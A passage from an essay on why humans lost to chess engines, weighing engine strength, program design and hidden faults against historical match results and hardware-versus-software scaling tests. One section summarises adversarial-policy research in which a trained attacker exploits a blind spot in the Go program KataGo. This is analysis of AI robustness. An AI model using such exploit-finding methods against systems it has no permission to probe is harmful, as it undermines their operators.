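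Learning methods later did much of this without rules. Kaufman describes the engines of the 20th century as strong tactically but "pretty weak positionally". He says that neural-network engines "are better in closed positions", have a "much better understanding of non-forcing play", and are much more accurate about zugzwang, where a player would be fine if he didn't have to move. If he had to name one improvement, it would be that they judge the value of space better. His list closely matches the weaknesses that Levy and Nakamura exploited.

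Kaufman supports this view by comparing Leela with Rybka 3. In a main line of the King's Indian Defence, where White has more space, Rybka gives White an advantage of +0.19 and Leela gives +0.60. In a sharp line of the Modern Benoni, Rybka gives Black a slight advantage, at −0.11, while Leela gives White +0.85.

The two engines use different units. Kaufman estimates that a clean extra pawn now shows as about +1.4, so Rybka's scores need to be multiplied by about 1.4 to compare them with Leela's. This raises Rybka's King's Indian score to only +0.27, so a real disagreement remains. But in the Benko Gambit, where he gives +0.50 for Rybka and +0.80 for Leela, the corrected Rybka score is about +0.7, which removes most of the difference. The comparison also treats Leela's scores as correct. For the Benoni line, Kaufman adds that White scored five points out of seven in his database, but seven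 games is a very small sample.

Space is more complicated than his summary suggests, too. Rybka's loss to Nakamura showed that an engine also has to detect when space is worth little.

The timing is a serious problem for this explanation. AlphaZero appeared in 2017, and Stockfish gained its neural network in 2020. By then people had been losing to engines with hand-written evaluations for more than a decade. Learning therefore can't explain why humans stopped winning, though it may explain why nobody has revived the old methods since. For the earlier period, the design view has to rely on repairs made by hand, and Kaufman, who made some of them, still says the hand-written engines handled closed positions worse.

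Better software can support either the design view or the strength view. Regan cites an experiment in which a current engine on a smartphone trounced a ten-year-old one on hardware fifty times as fast. New software evidently mattered more than hardware there, but if it gained by pruning better, the result was a deeper search, which supports the strength view. The design view therefore has to be the narrower claim that a programmer or a training method removed a specific fault that the old program would still have shown on a much faster machine.

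### The hidden-fault view

Copeland claims that engines "don't (and possibly can't) understand" some positions that strong humans can, yet he also claims that the best humans would have no hope of winning a game against the top engines. He does not say how both can be true. On the hidden-fault view, an engine's misjudgement of a position affects a game only if somebody reaches that position, and a person trying to get there loses to the engine's calculation on the way.

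The argument assumes that every practical engine has faults of this kind. In *The New Chess World Champion*, Regan reasons that if no compact perfect strategy for chess exists, "an all-knowing adversary" can steer any fixed strategy to positions where it fails. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) similarly write in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, "must have weak spots" because optimal play in Go is beyond any computer.

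They also assume that a program that learns by playing against itself tends to correct the weaknesses that are easy to find, leaving those that its usual opponents don't find. Its rating comes from games against the same sort of opponent, so the rating doesn't reflect those weaknesses either.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it loses to amateur Go players. A list of ratings cannot represent these results, because the amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats the amateur. They are evidence that KataGo has a specific weakness, since a stronger player would have beaten the amateurs as well. The researchers concluded that "capabilities are not enough" to make a system robust.

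People had trained with KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. After the attacking program found the main weakness, a Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and used it to beat strong programs unaided. In that case, people only needed help finding the weakness. Chess may differ, because a long winning line against an engine could be too exact for a person to play even after studying it.

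*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) calls good worst-case performance an unsolved problem, even in Go, where such faults looked easy to remove. They looked easy to remove because Go programs are far better than people on average, improving the defence need not weaken normal play, and the main exploit is clear enough that a person can tell a novice how to avoid it.

Whether any of this carries over to chess depends largely on draws. A chess engine does not need optimal play to avoid losing, because any move that keeps the draw will do, so it can misjudge many positions and still be hard to beat. Regan notes that Go has a "hair-trigger difference between win and loss", while a strong chess engine might draw some share of its games against any strategy. To secure those draws, he adds, it might have to choose slightly inferior moves at random, so that an opponent who knew its habits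 could not prepare a win in advance.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They also cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that in real games circles of this kind become rarer as skill increases. That argument favours the strength view, although the attacker built by Wang and colleagues is a counterexample in Go.

Copeland's chess examples show that engines misjudge some positions, but not that an opponent could bring them about from the starting position. Some are composed studies, and he says that opening theory rarely produces anything like them. His list also includes positions that an engine eventually gets right, because he counts a position as one that humans understand better if a strong player grasps the idea quickly while an engine has to search very deeply.

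### Where the views part

The three explanations can overlap, since engines may have become stronger and lost some faults while keeping others. But they imply different answers to five questions.

| Question | Strength view | Design view | Hidden-fault view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did human success fall in step with engine strength? | Yes, whatever the program's design | Only partly; it dropped when programmers repaired particular faults | Yes, because stronger engines stop people from reaching the faults |
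| With design fixed, does more computing remove the error? | Yes, given enough of it | No, for the faults that players exploited | Sometimes, but serious errors remain |
| Do the remaining misjudgements cost points? | Very rarely | Mainly in engines that lack the repair | Seldom against people, often against an opponent that aims at them |
| Does a tireless automated opponent succeed where people fail? | Only by being stronger overall | Yes against old designs, rarely against new ones | Yes, even if it plays poor chess otherwise |
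| Does human exploitation return when the engine starts a piece down? | People score more, but anti-computer play gives no special benefit | The old methods work only on engines that still have the old faults | Yes, because the extra piece lets people survive long enough to reach the faults |

The historical question is the hardest to settle because hardware and programs improved in the same years. Regan counts only a few hundred notable games between people and machines at normal time limits over forty years. A player rated 400 points below an engine should score about 9 per cent. If players who chose closed positions regularly scored much higher than their ratings predicted against one kind of program, but not against another with the same rating, that would support the design view.

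An experiment on a single program can separate the effects of computing power and design more directly. The experimenter keeps the program unchanged, gives it more and more time, and sees whether its wrong score changes. Torch's king move passed this test at depth 34. Fritz 9 still misjudged Mackenzie's blocked position after fifteen minutes, but that is only five times the usual three minutes per move, or a little over two doublings. A failure would count against the strength view only if the test covered a much wider range of times.

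Judging how a misjudgement affects the result requires looking at the engine's moves as well as its evaluation. An engine that evaluates a dead draw as a four-pawn advantage loses nothing if it never had a win. It loses half a point if it gave up a winning position to reach that draw, or if it missed such a draw when defending.

A failed automated attack on a chess engine proves little, because the search may have missed a winning line. A successful one would prove that the engine has a fault that can be reached in play, provided that the attacker isn't simply the better player. To check for that, Wang and colleagues also tested their attacker against amateurs.

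Handicap games bear on all three views because an extra piece takes away the engine's drawing margin. A knight is worth about three pawns, several times Kaufman's 0.7, so the engine starts from a lost position and has to rely on human mistakes. If people then win by keeping the position closed, that could be anti-computer play or just a sensible way to protect an advantage. *Knight Slays Dragon*, David Smerdon's account of his match with Komodo at knight odds, gives both kinds of reason for choosing the Stonewall Dutch, an opening that fixes the central pawns early. It limits tactics, where an engine is most dangerous, and keeps Black's king safe, which any player with an extra piece would want. Closing the position doesn't always hurt the engine. When Benjamin had "five-move odds", Komodo kept the position closed and so got a playable game, although people had expected the handicap to favour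 him hugely. Separating the explanations would require games from closed and open positions in which the human starts with the same advantage.

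## The match record from 1978 to 2018

In 1984 David Levy, who had given up tournament chess, won all four games against the reigning world computer chess champion. In 2006 the human world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, played six games against a program on a personal computer and won none. The table lists the period's main matches in which both sides started with all their pieces.

| Year | Human | Program | Score (human first) | Human share of points |
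|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | David Levy | Chess 4.7 | 3½–1½ | 70% |
| 1984 | David Levy | Cray Blitz | 4–0 | 100% |
| 1989 | David Levy | Deep Thought | 0–4 | 0% |
| 1993 | Bent Larsen | Deep Blue prototype | 2½–1½ | 63% |
| 1996 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 | 67% |
| 1997 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ | 42% |
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 | 50% |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 | 50% |
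| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 | 50% |
| 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ | 8% |
| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 | 33% |

### Levy's matches and the Deep Thought years

Levy made his bet in 1968 but saw no point in a formal challenge match before 1977 because, as he explains in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, no program was good enough until Chess 4.5 began doing well.

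Accounts of the 1978 match give two different scores, 3½–1½ and 4½–1½. The larger one requires six games, but the Chessprogramming wiki has the moves of only five. Levy drew the first, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth, for a score of 3½–1½. That was enough to win a six-game match, so a sixth game could not have changed the winner.

Levy's 4–0 win over Cray Blitz in 1984 overstates his advantage. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where one of the program's authors worked, Cray Blitz lost the second and third games because of hardware failures. Only two games were therefore a proper test of its chess. Robert Hyatt, another of its authors, didn't think the team could have won the match even without the technical problems.

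Five years later Levy, the bookmakers' strong favourite, lost 0–4 to Deep Thought. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* attributes the loss partly to lack of practice, since he had not competed seriously for more than ten years and blundered too often. But he had not played seriously for about five years when he beat Cray Blitz, so lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. Peter Jansen, who operated Deep Thought, told Levy afterwards that the team had added 30 new terms to the machine's evaluation before the match.

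Levy also played at least one of the games in a way that suited the machine. In the third, he left a bishop where a pawn could take it and brought out his queen instead. By move 11 he had two pawns for the bishop and an attack on Black's king, which had moved to c7. The attack failed and he resigned after 22 moves. Attacking like this was the opposite of the waiting strategy that had worked for him before, so the 0–4 match isn't a clean test of that strategy.

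Other players were still beating Deep Thought. Kasparov had won both games of a fast match against it earlier in 1989. It lost to the former world champion Anatoly Karpov in February 1990, after both sides made mistakes in an endgame that should have been a draw (Müller and Schaeffer, *Man Versus Machine*, 2018). In 1991 the Australian master Darryl Johansen beat it by pushing a pawn to d5 on move 7 to close the centre, because he knew that it handled closed positions badly. Its only active plan was to advance its f-pawn to f5, but it made waiting moves instead while Johansen built up an attack on the queenside and won in 37 moves.

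The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen used a related idea in 1993 against a prototype of Deep Blue. In the first game he exchanged all the machine's knights, leaving it with two bishops in a position too closed for them to be useful. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its builders, thought this would not have worked if the team had programmed the machine to exchange pawns and open lines for the bishops. The team had also limited its search depth in complex positions because they feared it would use too much time. After they corrected the settings, the other three games were draws. Larsen called it nonsense to think that the team could beat Kasparov in 1994 and guessed that it might take twenty more years. Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov in 1997.

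### Team events

Single matches are small samples, so the two annual team events show the trend better. The Harvard Cup, held in the United States from 1989 to 1995 with a break in 1990, allowed only grandmasters on the human side and gave each player 25 minutes per game. The Aegon tournaments, held in The Hague from 1986 to 1997, had a much more mixed human field, and in every game a person played a computer.

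| Year | Harvard Cup (humans first) | Human share | Aegon (humans first) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | – | – | 53–43 | 55.2% |
| 1989 | 13½–2½ | 84.4% | 57½–23 | 71.4% |
| 1990 | – | – | 47–37 | 56.0% |
| 1991 | 12–4 | 75.0% | 74–46 | 61.7% |
| 1992 | 18–7 | 72.0% | humans level or ahead | – |
| 1993 | 27–9 | 75.0% | 93½–98½ | 48.7% |
| 1994 | 29½–18½ | 61.5% | 114–114 | 50.0% |
| 1995 | 23½–12½ | 65.3% | computers ahead | – |
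| 1996 | – | – | 137½–162½ | 45.8% |
| 1997 | – | – | 148½–151½ | 49.5% |

By the Elo formula, the grandmasters' score in the 1989 Harvard Cup was equivalent to a rating advantage of about 290 points over the programs. The gap had shrunk to about 80 points by 1994 and was about 110 in 1995. It probably narrowed by more than this, because the 1989 field included Deep Thought, HiTech and ChipTest, three of the strongest machines in the world, which ran on special hardware. From 1991 the grandmasters mostly faced commercial programs on microcomputers. Müller and Schaeffer point out that nobody knows how the top machines would have done in the last Cup.

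The Harvard Cup also shows how quickly a player could lose a reputation for beating computers. Joel Benjamin entered the 1995 event with 14 wins, five draws and no losses against programs in the Cup, then lost his first game there to Chessmaster 4000, a program sold for home computers. A year earlier, he had steered the program WChess into an early queenless middlegame that he expected it to misplay, but it didn't, and the game was drawn. At Aegon in 1995, Susan Polgar, soon to be women's world champion, followed the standard advice and simplified into an endgame against MChess Pro, but lost.

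The computers first outscored the humans at Aegon in 1993, although the Chesspedia gives the year as 1996. *Chess* (Hartston 1993), a newspaper column written that May, reports a computer win by 98½ to 93½ and calls it the first in the history of the event. The standings in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Aegon 1993* confirm the score, since the points of the 32 human entries add up to 93½ out of 192. One of the 32 "computers" was Drei Hirn, in which a person chose between moves suggested by two programs. Without its six games, the computers would still have won by 94½ to 91½.

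The next year, humans and computers tied at 114 points each, with more grandmasters on the human side than before, according to Maeser's *AEGON Tournament* (1994). The computers won clearly in 1995, and The Independent reported that they were already well ahead after four rounds.

The 1989 Aegon scores add up to 80½ because a communications equipment failure prevented one game. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Aegon 1989* explains that the organisers gave the human a win for that game but let HiTech play an extra one, which it drew without affecting its opponent's score. In 1990 HiTech shared the top score of 5 out of 6 and won on tie-break, the only time a computer won the tournament, according to the wiki's *Aegon 1990*. The 1991 total of 74–46 is the sum of the individual scores in the wiki's *Aegon 1991*.

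Even after the computers had moved ahead on average, some players still beat every program they met. Three grandmasters scored 6 out of 6: John van der Wiel in 1991, Yasser Seirawan in 1996 and Yona Kosashvili in 1997. The international master Johan van Mil scored 5½ in 1997. MIT News' *LCS software checks in at chess tournament* describes his last game, against MIT's program Cilkchess, which needed only a draw to finish first among the computers. Its programmer, Don Dailey, saw it make a losing mistake early in the game and knew that the consequence lay beyond its search horizon. Van Mil saw the mistake too. Cilkchess examined 2.5 million positions a second, about 800 times as many as Levy's opponents of the late 1970s.

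David Bronstein, who had drawn a world championship match in 1951, is the best example of someone who learned to play against computers. He lost to HiTech in 1990 but scored 11½ out of 12 in 1992 and 1993. Unlike Levy, he preferred complications, though he acknowledged the conventional advice to aim for dull, closed positions. He would give up a pawn so that the program overrated its position and played too optimistically, then attack its king.

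HiTech lost to Bronstein in 1993 in another way that a piece count would not have detected. On move 30 it captured a pawn with a rook, which made the material roughly level, but the rook was trapped on c4. Bronstein was therefore well ahead, and he won ten moves later.

Bronstein scored at least 4 out of 6 in each of his eight Aegon tournaments. Counting only 4 for each of the last three, where his exact scores are not known, he made at least 36½ out of 48, or 76 per cent. A player normally needs a rating 200 points above the opposition to score that well. Bronstein was rated 2405 in 1993, so this would be a normal result for him if the programs averaged about 2200. They were probably stronger by the end. In 1997 Alex Kure, a computer expert rated above 2200, scored only 1½ out of 6 and was pleased with it.

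Bronstein's results are good evidence, though not proof, that knowing how to play computers helped beyond ordinary chess strength. He was in his late sixties and early seventies, and his rating may have understated how well he could play in a short event that he enjoyed. He also stands out because he did so well, and among dozens of regular participants somebody was bound to do so by chance.

### Kasparov against Deep Blue

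Kasparov lost the first game of his 1996 match with Deep Blue, the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. He then studied the machine's play, found weaknesses, and won three and drew two of the remaining games. Schaeffer and Plaat report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) that most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six in the rematch.

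IBM prepared for the 1997 match in secret, so Kasparov had little chance to study the new version before he played it. Outsiders knew that the team had rebuilt its chess chips and hired Benjamin, who worked full-time on the machine's chess knowledge from August 1996. The machine was also twice as fast as the year before, though that adds only about 0.4 of a ply to the search depth.

Kasparov opened the first game with the Réti, which holds back the central pawns. Deep Blue suddenly opened the position, but he had calculated the complications correctly. He gave up a rook for a minor piece and a pawn, exchanged pieces, and won with two connected passed pawns. None of his pieces went beyond his fourth rank during the game.

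In the second game Kasparov had Black and chose a passive line of the Ruy Lopez because it leads to closed positions. Deep Blue outplayed him. At one point it could have won material by moving its queen to b6, but it moved a bishop to e4 instead, which denied Black any counterplay. Kasparov could not believe a machine had chosen this move and suggested that a person had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat offer a simpler explanation, that deep search accounts for what Kasparov called "a very human sense of danger". Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move, five times its normal allowance, and its search found that the queen move would give Kasparov good compensation. The bishop move kept the gains without allowing that compensation, and all of this was within Deep Blue's search depth.

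Kasparov then resigned a drawn position. Analysts on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, in a line slightly too long for Deep Blue to have seen. His team waited until lunch the next day to tell him.

The next three games were draws. Kasparov had a dominating position in the third but gave up a pawn and never came close to winning. In the fourth he chose a defence he had never played in a tournament and reached a cramped position. He then built a large advantage but missed at least one win in the endgame. Many people expected him to win the fifth, but Deep Blue left his advancing pawn alone and drew by perpetual check.

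The sixth game lasted less than an hour. Kasparov played the Caro-Kann, a defence he rarely used against people, and on move 7 made a pawn move that was a well-known mistake in that position. Schaeffer and Plaat think he simply reversed the order of two moves. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves and lost the match by 3½ to 2½.

Kasparov's choice of openings probably hurt him. Both of his losses came in defences that he knew mainly from the White side and that his old rival Karpov played as Black. He later reached a similar verdict, saying he had been playing "anti-Kasparov chess".

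Kramnik, who analysed the games a few years later, remained convinced that Kasparov was the stronger player and had lost his nerve. The usual argument for this is that Kasparov resigned a drawn position. If he had found the perpetual check, the match would have ended 3–3, all else equal. But analysis also showed that Deep Blue could have drawn the first game after the queens came off. With both mistakes corrected, Deep Blue still wins 3½–2½, and Kasparov gets back to 3–3 only if he also wins the fourth game, where he missed a win. The result is a poor guide to which side was better, but it is hard to call it a fluke.

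### From Bahrain to Hydra

Kramnik played Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002 under unusually favourable conditions, none of which Kasparov had had in 1997. The programmers had to freeze the program before the match, and Kramnik had a copy to practise against for several months. If a game went beyond 56 moves, he could adjourn until the next day and analyse the position overnight with that copy.

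The preparation seemed to work at first, and Kramnik won two of the first four games and drew the other two. He lost the fifth by blundering a piece. In the sixth, while still leading the match, he made the failed piece sacrifice described earlier and later resigned. Analysts afterwards thought that Fritz probably could not have forced a win, so Kramnik, like Kasparov, may have resigned a drawn position because he trusted the machine's calculation too much. The last two games were draws, and the match ended 4–4.

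Kasparov, no longer champion but still the highest-rated player, drew two matches against programs in 2003. He and Deep Junior won one game each and drew four. In November he and X3D Fritz also won one game each and drew the rest. His win over Fritz showed that the method Levy had used against earlier programs could still beat one strong enough to draw a match with him. He pushed a pawn to c5 early, locked the queenside and advanced there while Fritz moved its pieces back and forth, and he won in 45 moves.

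Teams of grandmasters then lost to three programs in Bilbao, by 3½–8½ in 2004 and by 4–8 in 2005. Between those events, in June 2005, the English grandmaster Michael Adams played Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware, in London. Adams was one of the ten highest-rated players in the world, but he drew one game and lost five, a score that corresponds to a gap of about 420 rating points.

Ruslan Ponomariov, a former FIDE (International Chess Federation) world champion, beat Fritz at the second Bilbao event in November 2005. Chess writers usually cite this as the last human win against a leading engine in a serious game at a classical time limit and without a handicap.

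Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in 2006, losing two games and drawing four. In one of the losses, he famously overlooked mate in one in a position he was otherwise in no danger of losing. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, Kramnik says that beating a top program was difficult but not totally impossible at the time, and that it became impossible within two or three years. He thinks humans had no chance by around 2010.

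### Whether the decline followed engine strength

Human results declined roughly in the order that the strength view predicts. Programs caught up with mixed fields of masters and amateurs in 1993. The best human lost a match four years later, and about a decade after that the best humans stopped winning games against programs. Hartston tentatively concluded in 1993 that the average computer had overtaken the average human opponent but not the best one, which describes the middle of this process well.

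The size of the drop also fits the programs' ratings. Müller and Schaeffer's history gives the leading programs approximate ratings of 2650 for 1990 to 1996, 2750 for 1996 and 1997, 2850 for 1998 to 2003 and over 3000 from 2004. Kasparov, rated 2820 in 1997, should have scored about 3.6 points out of six against a 2750 program, but he scored 2½. Adams and Kramnik were each rated about 2740 or 2750 when they lost in 2005 and 2006. Against a program rated 3000, they should have scored about 2¼ points between them in 12 games, and they scored 2½.

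This agreement is weaker than it looks, because historians estimate the ratings of old programs largely from their results against people. A program that humans find hard to beat gets a high rating by that method, whether it calculates deeply or has few faults to exploit. The hidden-fault view predicts the same gradual decline. The design view predicts sudden drops, but these would be hard to see in the results because the opponents in the table changed almost every time.

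The human players' form explains some individual scores better than it explains the trend. Levy was out of practice in 1989, Kasparov was demoralised by the end of his 1997 match, and Kramnik made two gross blunders in his two matches. In a six-game match, turning one loss into a draw raises the human's score by eight percentage points, which is enough to make the results from 1997 to 2003 indistinguishable from equality. Adams, however, would have needed two and a half more points to draw level.

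A lack of prize money is unlikely to have affected the championship matches much. The 1997 prize fund was 1.1 million dollars, with 700,000 for the winner, so Kasparov had a strong reason to try. Levy and Deep Thought played for 5,000 dollars. Aegon was more relaxed, and some participants thought the humans scored less because of it. In a 1997 newsgroup discussion, Andreas Mader passed on Kure's complaints about noise, smoking and conversations with the program operators during games. Chris Whittington, who had been there, replied that the strong players kept quiet and that others hushed anyone who disturbed them. Exner (1997), who had started the discussion, noted in *Aegon Results* that many of the humans looked well prepared, left the opening book early and closed the position.

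Short time limits favour the machine. Each player had 25 minutes at the Harvard Cup, so in a 60-move game a program had about 25 seconds per move instead of three minutes, which reduced its search depth by only about one ply. A person lost much of the time needed to check for tactical mistakes. Kasparov lost a 25-minute game to the commercial program Chess Genius in 1994, two years before his first loss to a machine at the normal speed. Grandmasters won every Harvard Cup, even though the format probably made the programs look better than they would have in slow games.

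Differences in hardware also make the years hard to compare. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team regarded the machine as several years ahead of personal computers in speed, which might explain why human champions did slightly better in 2002 and 2003 than Kasparov had done in 1997. But before his first match with Deep Fritz, Kramnik went through the 1997 games with Fritz running on a laptop. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when the choice depended on calculation, and usually a slightly better one when it depended on judgement. This shocked Kramnik, who had expected Deep Blue to be much stronger. His impression rests on only six games, all already public when he analysed them, but it suggests that a machine's speed is a poor measure of its strength.

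No reigning world champion has played a leading engine on level terms in a public match at a classical time limit since 2006, which leaves the biggest gap in the evidence. Organisers had little reason to pay for such a match once the result seemed certain. The claim that people can no longer win at all therefore rests mostly on the size of the rating gap and the judgement of players such as Kramnik, with very few games to check it against.

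Most later games without a handicap were fast and played online. In 2018 the American grandmaster Andrew Tang, a specialist in games of a minute or less, played Leela on Lichess. Leela was then in its first year of training and far weaker than it later became. In games this fast, a person can gain points by moving faster or lose them by mishandling the mouse, and neither has much to do with whether the engine misjudges closed positions.

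## Whether speed, chess knowledge or learning closed the gap

Matches against people can't show why engines improved, because computers got faster while programmers were adding chess knowledge. Matches between engines are more useful, because an experimenter can give an unchanged program more time, or give two programs equal time, and play thousands of games. The results show roughly how much each cause contributed to overall strength, which is only loosely connected to how an engine handles locked pawns.

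### What a doubling of speed is worth

Chess programmers long used a rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed adds 50 to 70 Elo points. Osterlund tested the rule in *Elo versus speed* because his own engine seemed to have gained far more when he made it twice as fast. Three engines (Stockfish, Crafty and his own Texel) played 14,976 games with 6, 12 or 24 seconds for 60 moves. Doubling the time from 6 to 12 seconds added between 146 and 182 points, and doubling it again added between 106 and 148. Larry Kaufman replied that the gain drops sharply with each further doubling, and that the old figure probably still held somewhere between blitz and tournament speed.

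The Stockfish project's test notes, *Useful data*, show the same decline. With 60 seconds per game and 0.6 seconds added per move, a copy of Stockfish with eight times as much time as another copy was 218 points stronger, or about 73 points for each of the three doublings. With 10 seconds per game and 0.1 seconds added per move, the same eightfold advantage was worth roughly 393 points, or 131 per doubling. In the forum thread *Stockfish 8*, Kai Laskos estimates that doubling that version's time from two and a half minutes per game adds about 90 points.

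Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, found a much smaller gain from doubling the search at the highest position counts. Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, matched Stockfish 8 against a copy that could examine only half as many positions per move, then kept halving the number. The results are uneven, but the gain from each doubling shrinks steeply as the number of positions rises.

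| Test | Doubling measured | Elo points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Hippke, Stockfish 8 | 4,300 to 8,500 positions a move | 335 |
| Osterlund, Stockfish | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds a move | 182 |
| Osterlund, Stockfish | 0.2 to 0.4 seconds a move | 144 |
| *Useful data*, Stockfish | average of three, from 10 seconds a game | 131 |
| *Useful data*, Stockfish | average of three, from 60 seconds a game | 73 |
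| Laskos, Stockfish 8 | 2.5 to 5 minutes a game | about 90 |
| Hippke, Stockfish 8 | 8.7 to 17.5 million positions a move | 14 |

Hippke's estimate of 14 points is probably too low. The match had only 100 games, so its margin of error is about 30 points even if four games in five are draws. The games also used no opening book, so the two copies started from a very balanced position.

Part of the decline comes from the way the Elo formula treats draws. Suppose the faster copy wins three games for every one it loses. If half the games are draws, it scores 62.5 per cent, which the formula converts to 89 points. If nine in ten are draws, it scores 52.5 per cent, or 17 points. In the thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reports that the gain per doubling falls much less when he leaves draws out. In Stockfish's 218-point match, for example, the copy with more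 time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434.

The choice of openings has a similar effect. In the Stockfish project's tests, version 17 was 164 points ahead of version 14 from unbalanced openings and 72 points ahead from balanced ones, with the same time limit. An engine's "Elo gain per doubling" therefore depends on the test conditions, and it is a poor guide to games against people, who lose to engines for different reasons than a slower copy of the engine does.

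Laskos extrapolated from the engine Komodo's games against itself to estimate the rating at which doubling the time would gain nothing and every game would be a draw. In *Doubling of time control* he puts it at 3700 to 3800, which he calls a guess. The figure applies to one program with one evaluation, so a program with a better evaluation could still win games at that speed.

Even by the old rule of thumb that each doubling of speed adds 50 to 70 rating points, speed is a strong candidate for what closed the gap in the period when people stopped winning. Hippke puts the speed of Stockfish 8 at about 1,000 positions a second on a 1989 home computer and 127,000 on a 1999 one. Those seven doublings would add between 350 and 490 points, about the difference between David Levy's rating and Kasparov's.

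### Old programs on new computers, and new programs on old ones

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to separate the effects of hardware and software. His post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* suggests testing the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship on new hardware, and a recent tournament-winning Stockfish on old hardware. Hippke ran both kinds of experiment with other programs.

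To see how a new program would play on old hardware, Hippke slowed down Stockfish 8 in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) until its rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level. Stockfish 8 was released in 2016 and still had a hand-written evaluation. It reached that rating at 68 million instructions a second, about the speed of a 486 home computer from 1994, three years before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. The 2021 follow-up measured positions per second instead and moved the hardware date from 1994 to 1997.

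Interpolating the follow-up's results puts Stockfish 8 at 2850 with about 83,000 positions per move. Deep Blue, which was probably not much stronger, examined about 36 billion in three minutes, some 400,000 times as many. The 2850 is an estimate based on engine rating lists and games between copies of one program, but even if it is wrong by 200 points, the ratio is still in the tens of thousands. Much of Deep Blue's speed went into examining positions that a better search would have skipped.

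Testing an old program on new hardware was harder because modern testing tools cannot run versions of Fritz from before 2001, so Hippke used Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the mid-1990s. Stockfish 14 won all 1,000 games in a trial run, from which Hippke could conclude only that the gap was large. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) then reports a longer run against Stockfish 13 on rented computers, with about two seconds per move. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games, all of them with White, and won none.

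That score put Rebel at about 2689, 941 points behind Stockfish. Rebel had been rated 2415 on a 1994 computer, so running about 200 times faster had added only 274 points, or 36 per doubling of speed. The full gap between Rebel on the 1994 computer and Stockfish 13 on a new one was 1,215 points, of which Hippke attributed 23 per cent to hardware and 77 per cent to software. In another test, Stockfish 13 was evenly matched with Rebel when it examined 20,000 positions per move and Rebel examined 16 million.

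The split between hardware and software looks different over a shorter period. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home processors became about eight times as fast in those years, which closed 189 points of a 379-point gap, or half. In the Stockfish project's own tests, where versions of Stockfish play only each other, the same gap was 631 points, so hardware closed 30 per cent of it.

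These percentages depend on which program gets the extra speed. The speed-up that gave Rebel 274 points gave Stockfish 8 about 430 on Hippke's scale. The testing method could explain this difference, because matches between copies of one program exaggerate rating gaps. If they exaggerated this gap as much as the one between Stockfish 3 and 13, the 430 points would shrink to about 260.

The Stockfish project's matches between versions 14 and 17, with more than 35,000 pairs of games in each, give better evidence that newer programs make more use of speed. When version 17 had ten seconds per game, version 14 needed about six times as much time to match it, and when version 17 had 60 seconds, version 14 needed about 16 times as much. Search design explains part of this. Stockfish 10 examined 135 million positions to complete a nominal 30-ply search from the starting position, and Stockfish 17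 examined 6.3 million. The newer tree grows by a factor of only about 1.7 per ply, so doubling the speed adds about 1.3 ply, compared with 0.4 for the full-width search of Deep Blue's day. However, nominal depth overstates what the engine has examined, because it searches most moves to a much smaller depth.

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the highest machine rating on the Swedish computer chess list passed the highest human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. Hippke's result suggests that better software could have done this on a home computer in 1997, without faster hardware. But nobody then knew how to write that software, and programmers found many of the improvements by running huge numbers of fast test games, which needed fast computers. Regan notes that programmers now also set evaluation weights by massive testing. Some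 of the software progress measured in these experiments therefore depended on hardware that became available later.

### Chess knowledge written by hand

At the 2011 world computer championship, the program Jonny ran on more than 800 processor cores. In the discussion that followed Osterlund's test, Vincent Diepeveen, the programmer of the rival engine Diep, said that Jonny searched 40 ply deep at the championship, compared with just over 20 on a personal computer. By the rule of thumb, nine doublings should have added 630 points to its rating of about 2950. Jonny still castled queenside in a game against a program closely related to Rybka and, by Diepeveen's account, lost because of it. Diep once had the same fault, which he had fixed years earlier by changing its evaluation.

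This is one game, described by a competitor, and 800 cores do less than a single core running 800 times as fast. In the Stockfish project's one-minute tests, eight parallel threads added 179 points, while eight times the thinking time added 218. But here, running the same program much faster did not correct a positional mistake, and a few lines of chess knowledge corrected the same mistake in a slower program.

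Hand-written knowledge had limits of its own. Regan explains that programmers kept the evaluation linear so that the machine could compute it quickly. A linear evaluation is a sum,

e = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is a feature of the position, such as the number of rooks or of squares they can reach, and each w is its weight. In hundredths of a pawn, a rook is worth about 500 and a knight or bishop 300 to 350. Locked pawns reduce a rook's mobility score, but they leave its 500 points untouched. To mark the rook as useless, the programmer has to write a separate feature for the combination of a rook, no open file and no way to open one. Deciding whether a file can be opened may itself take a search.

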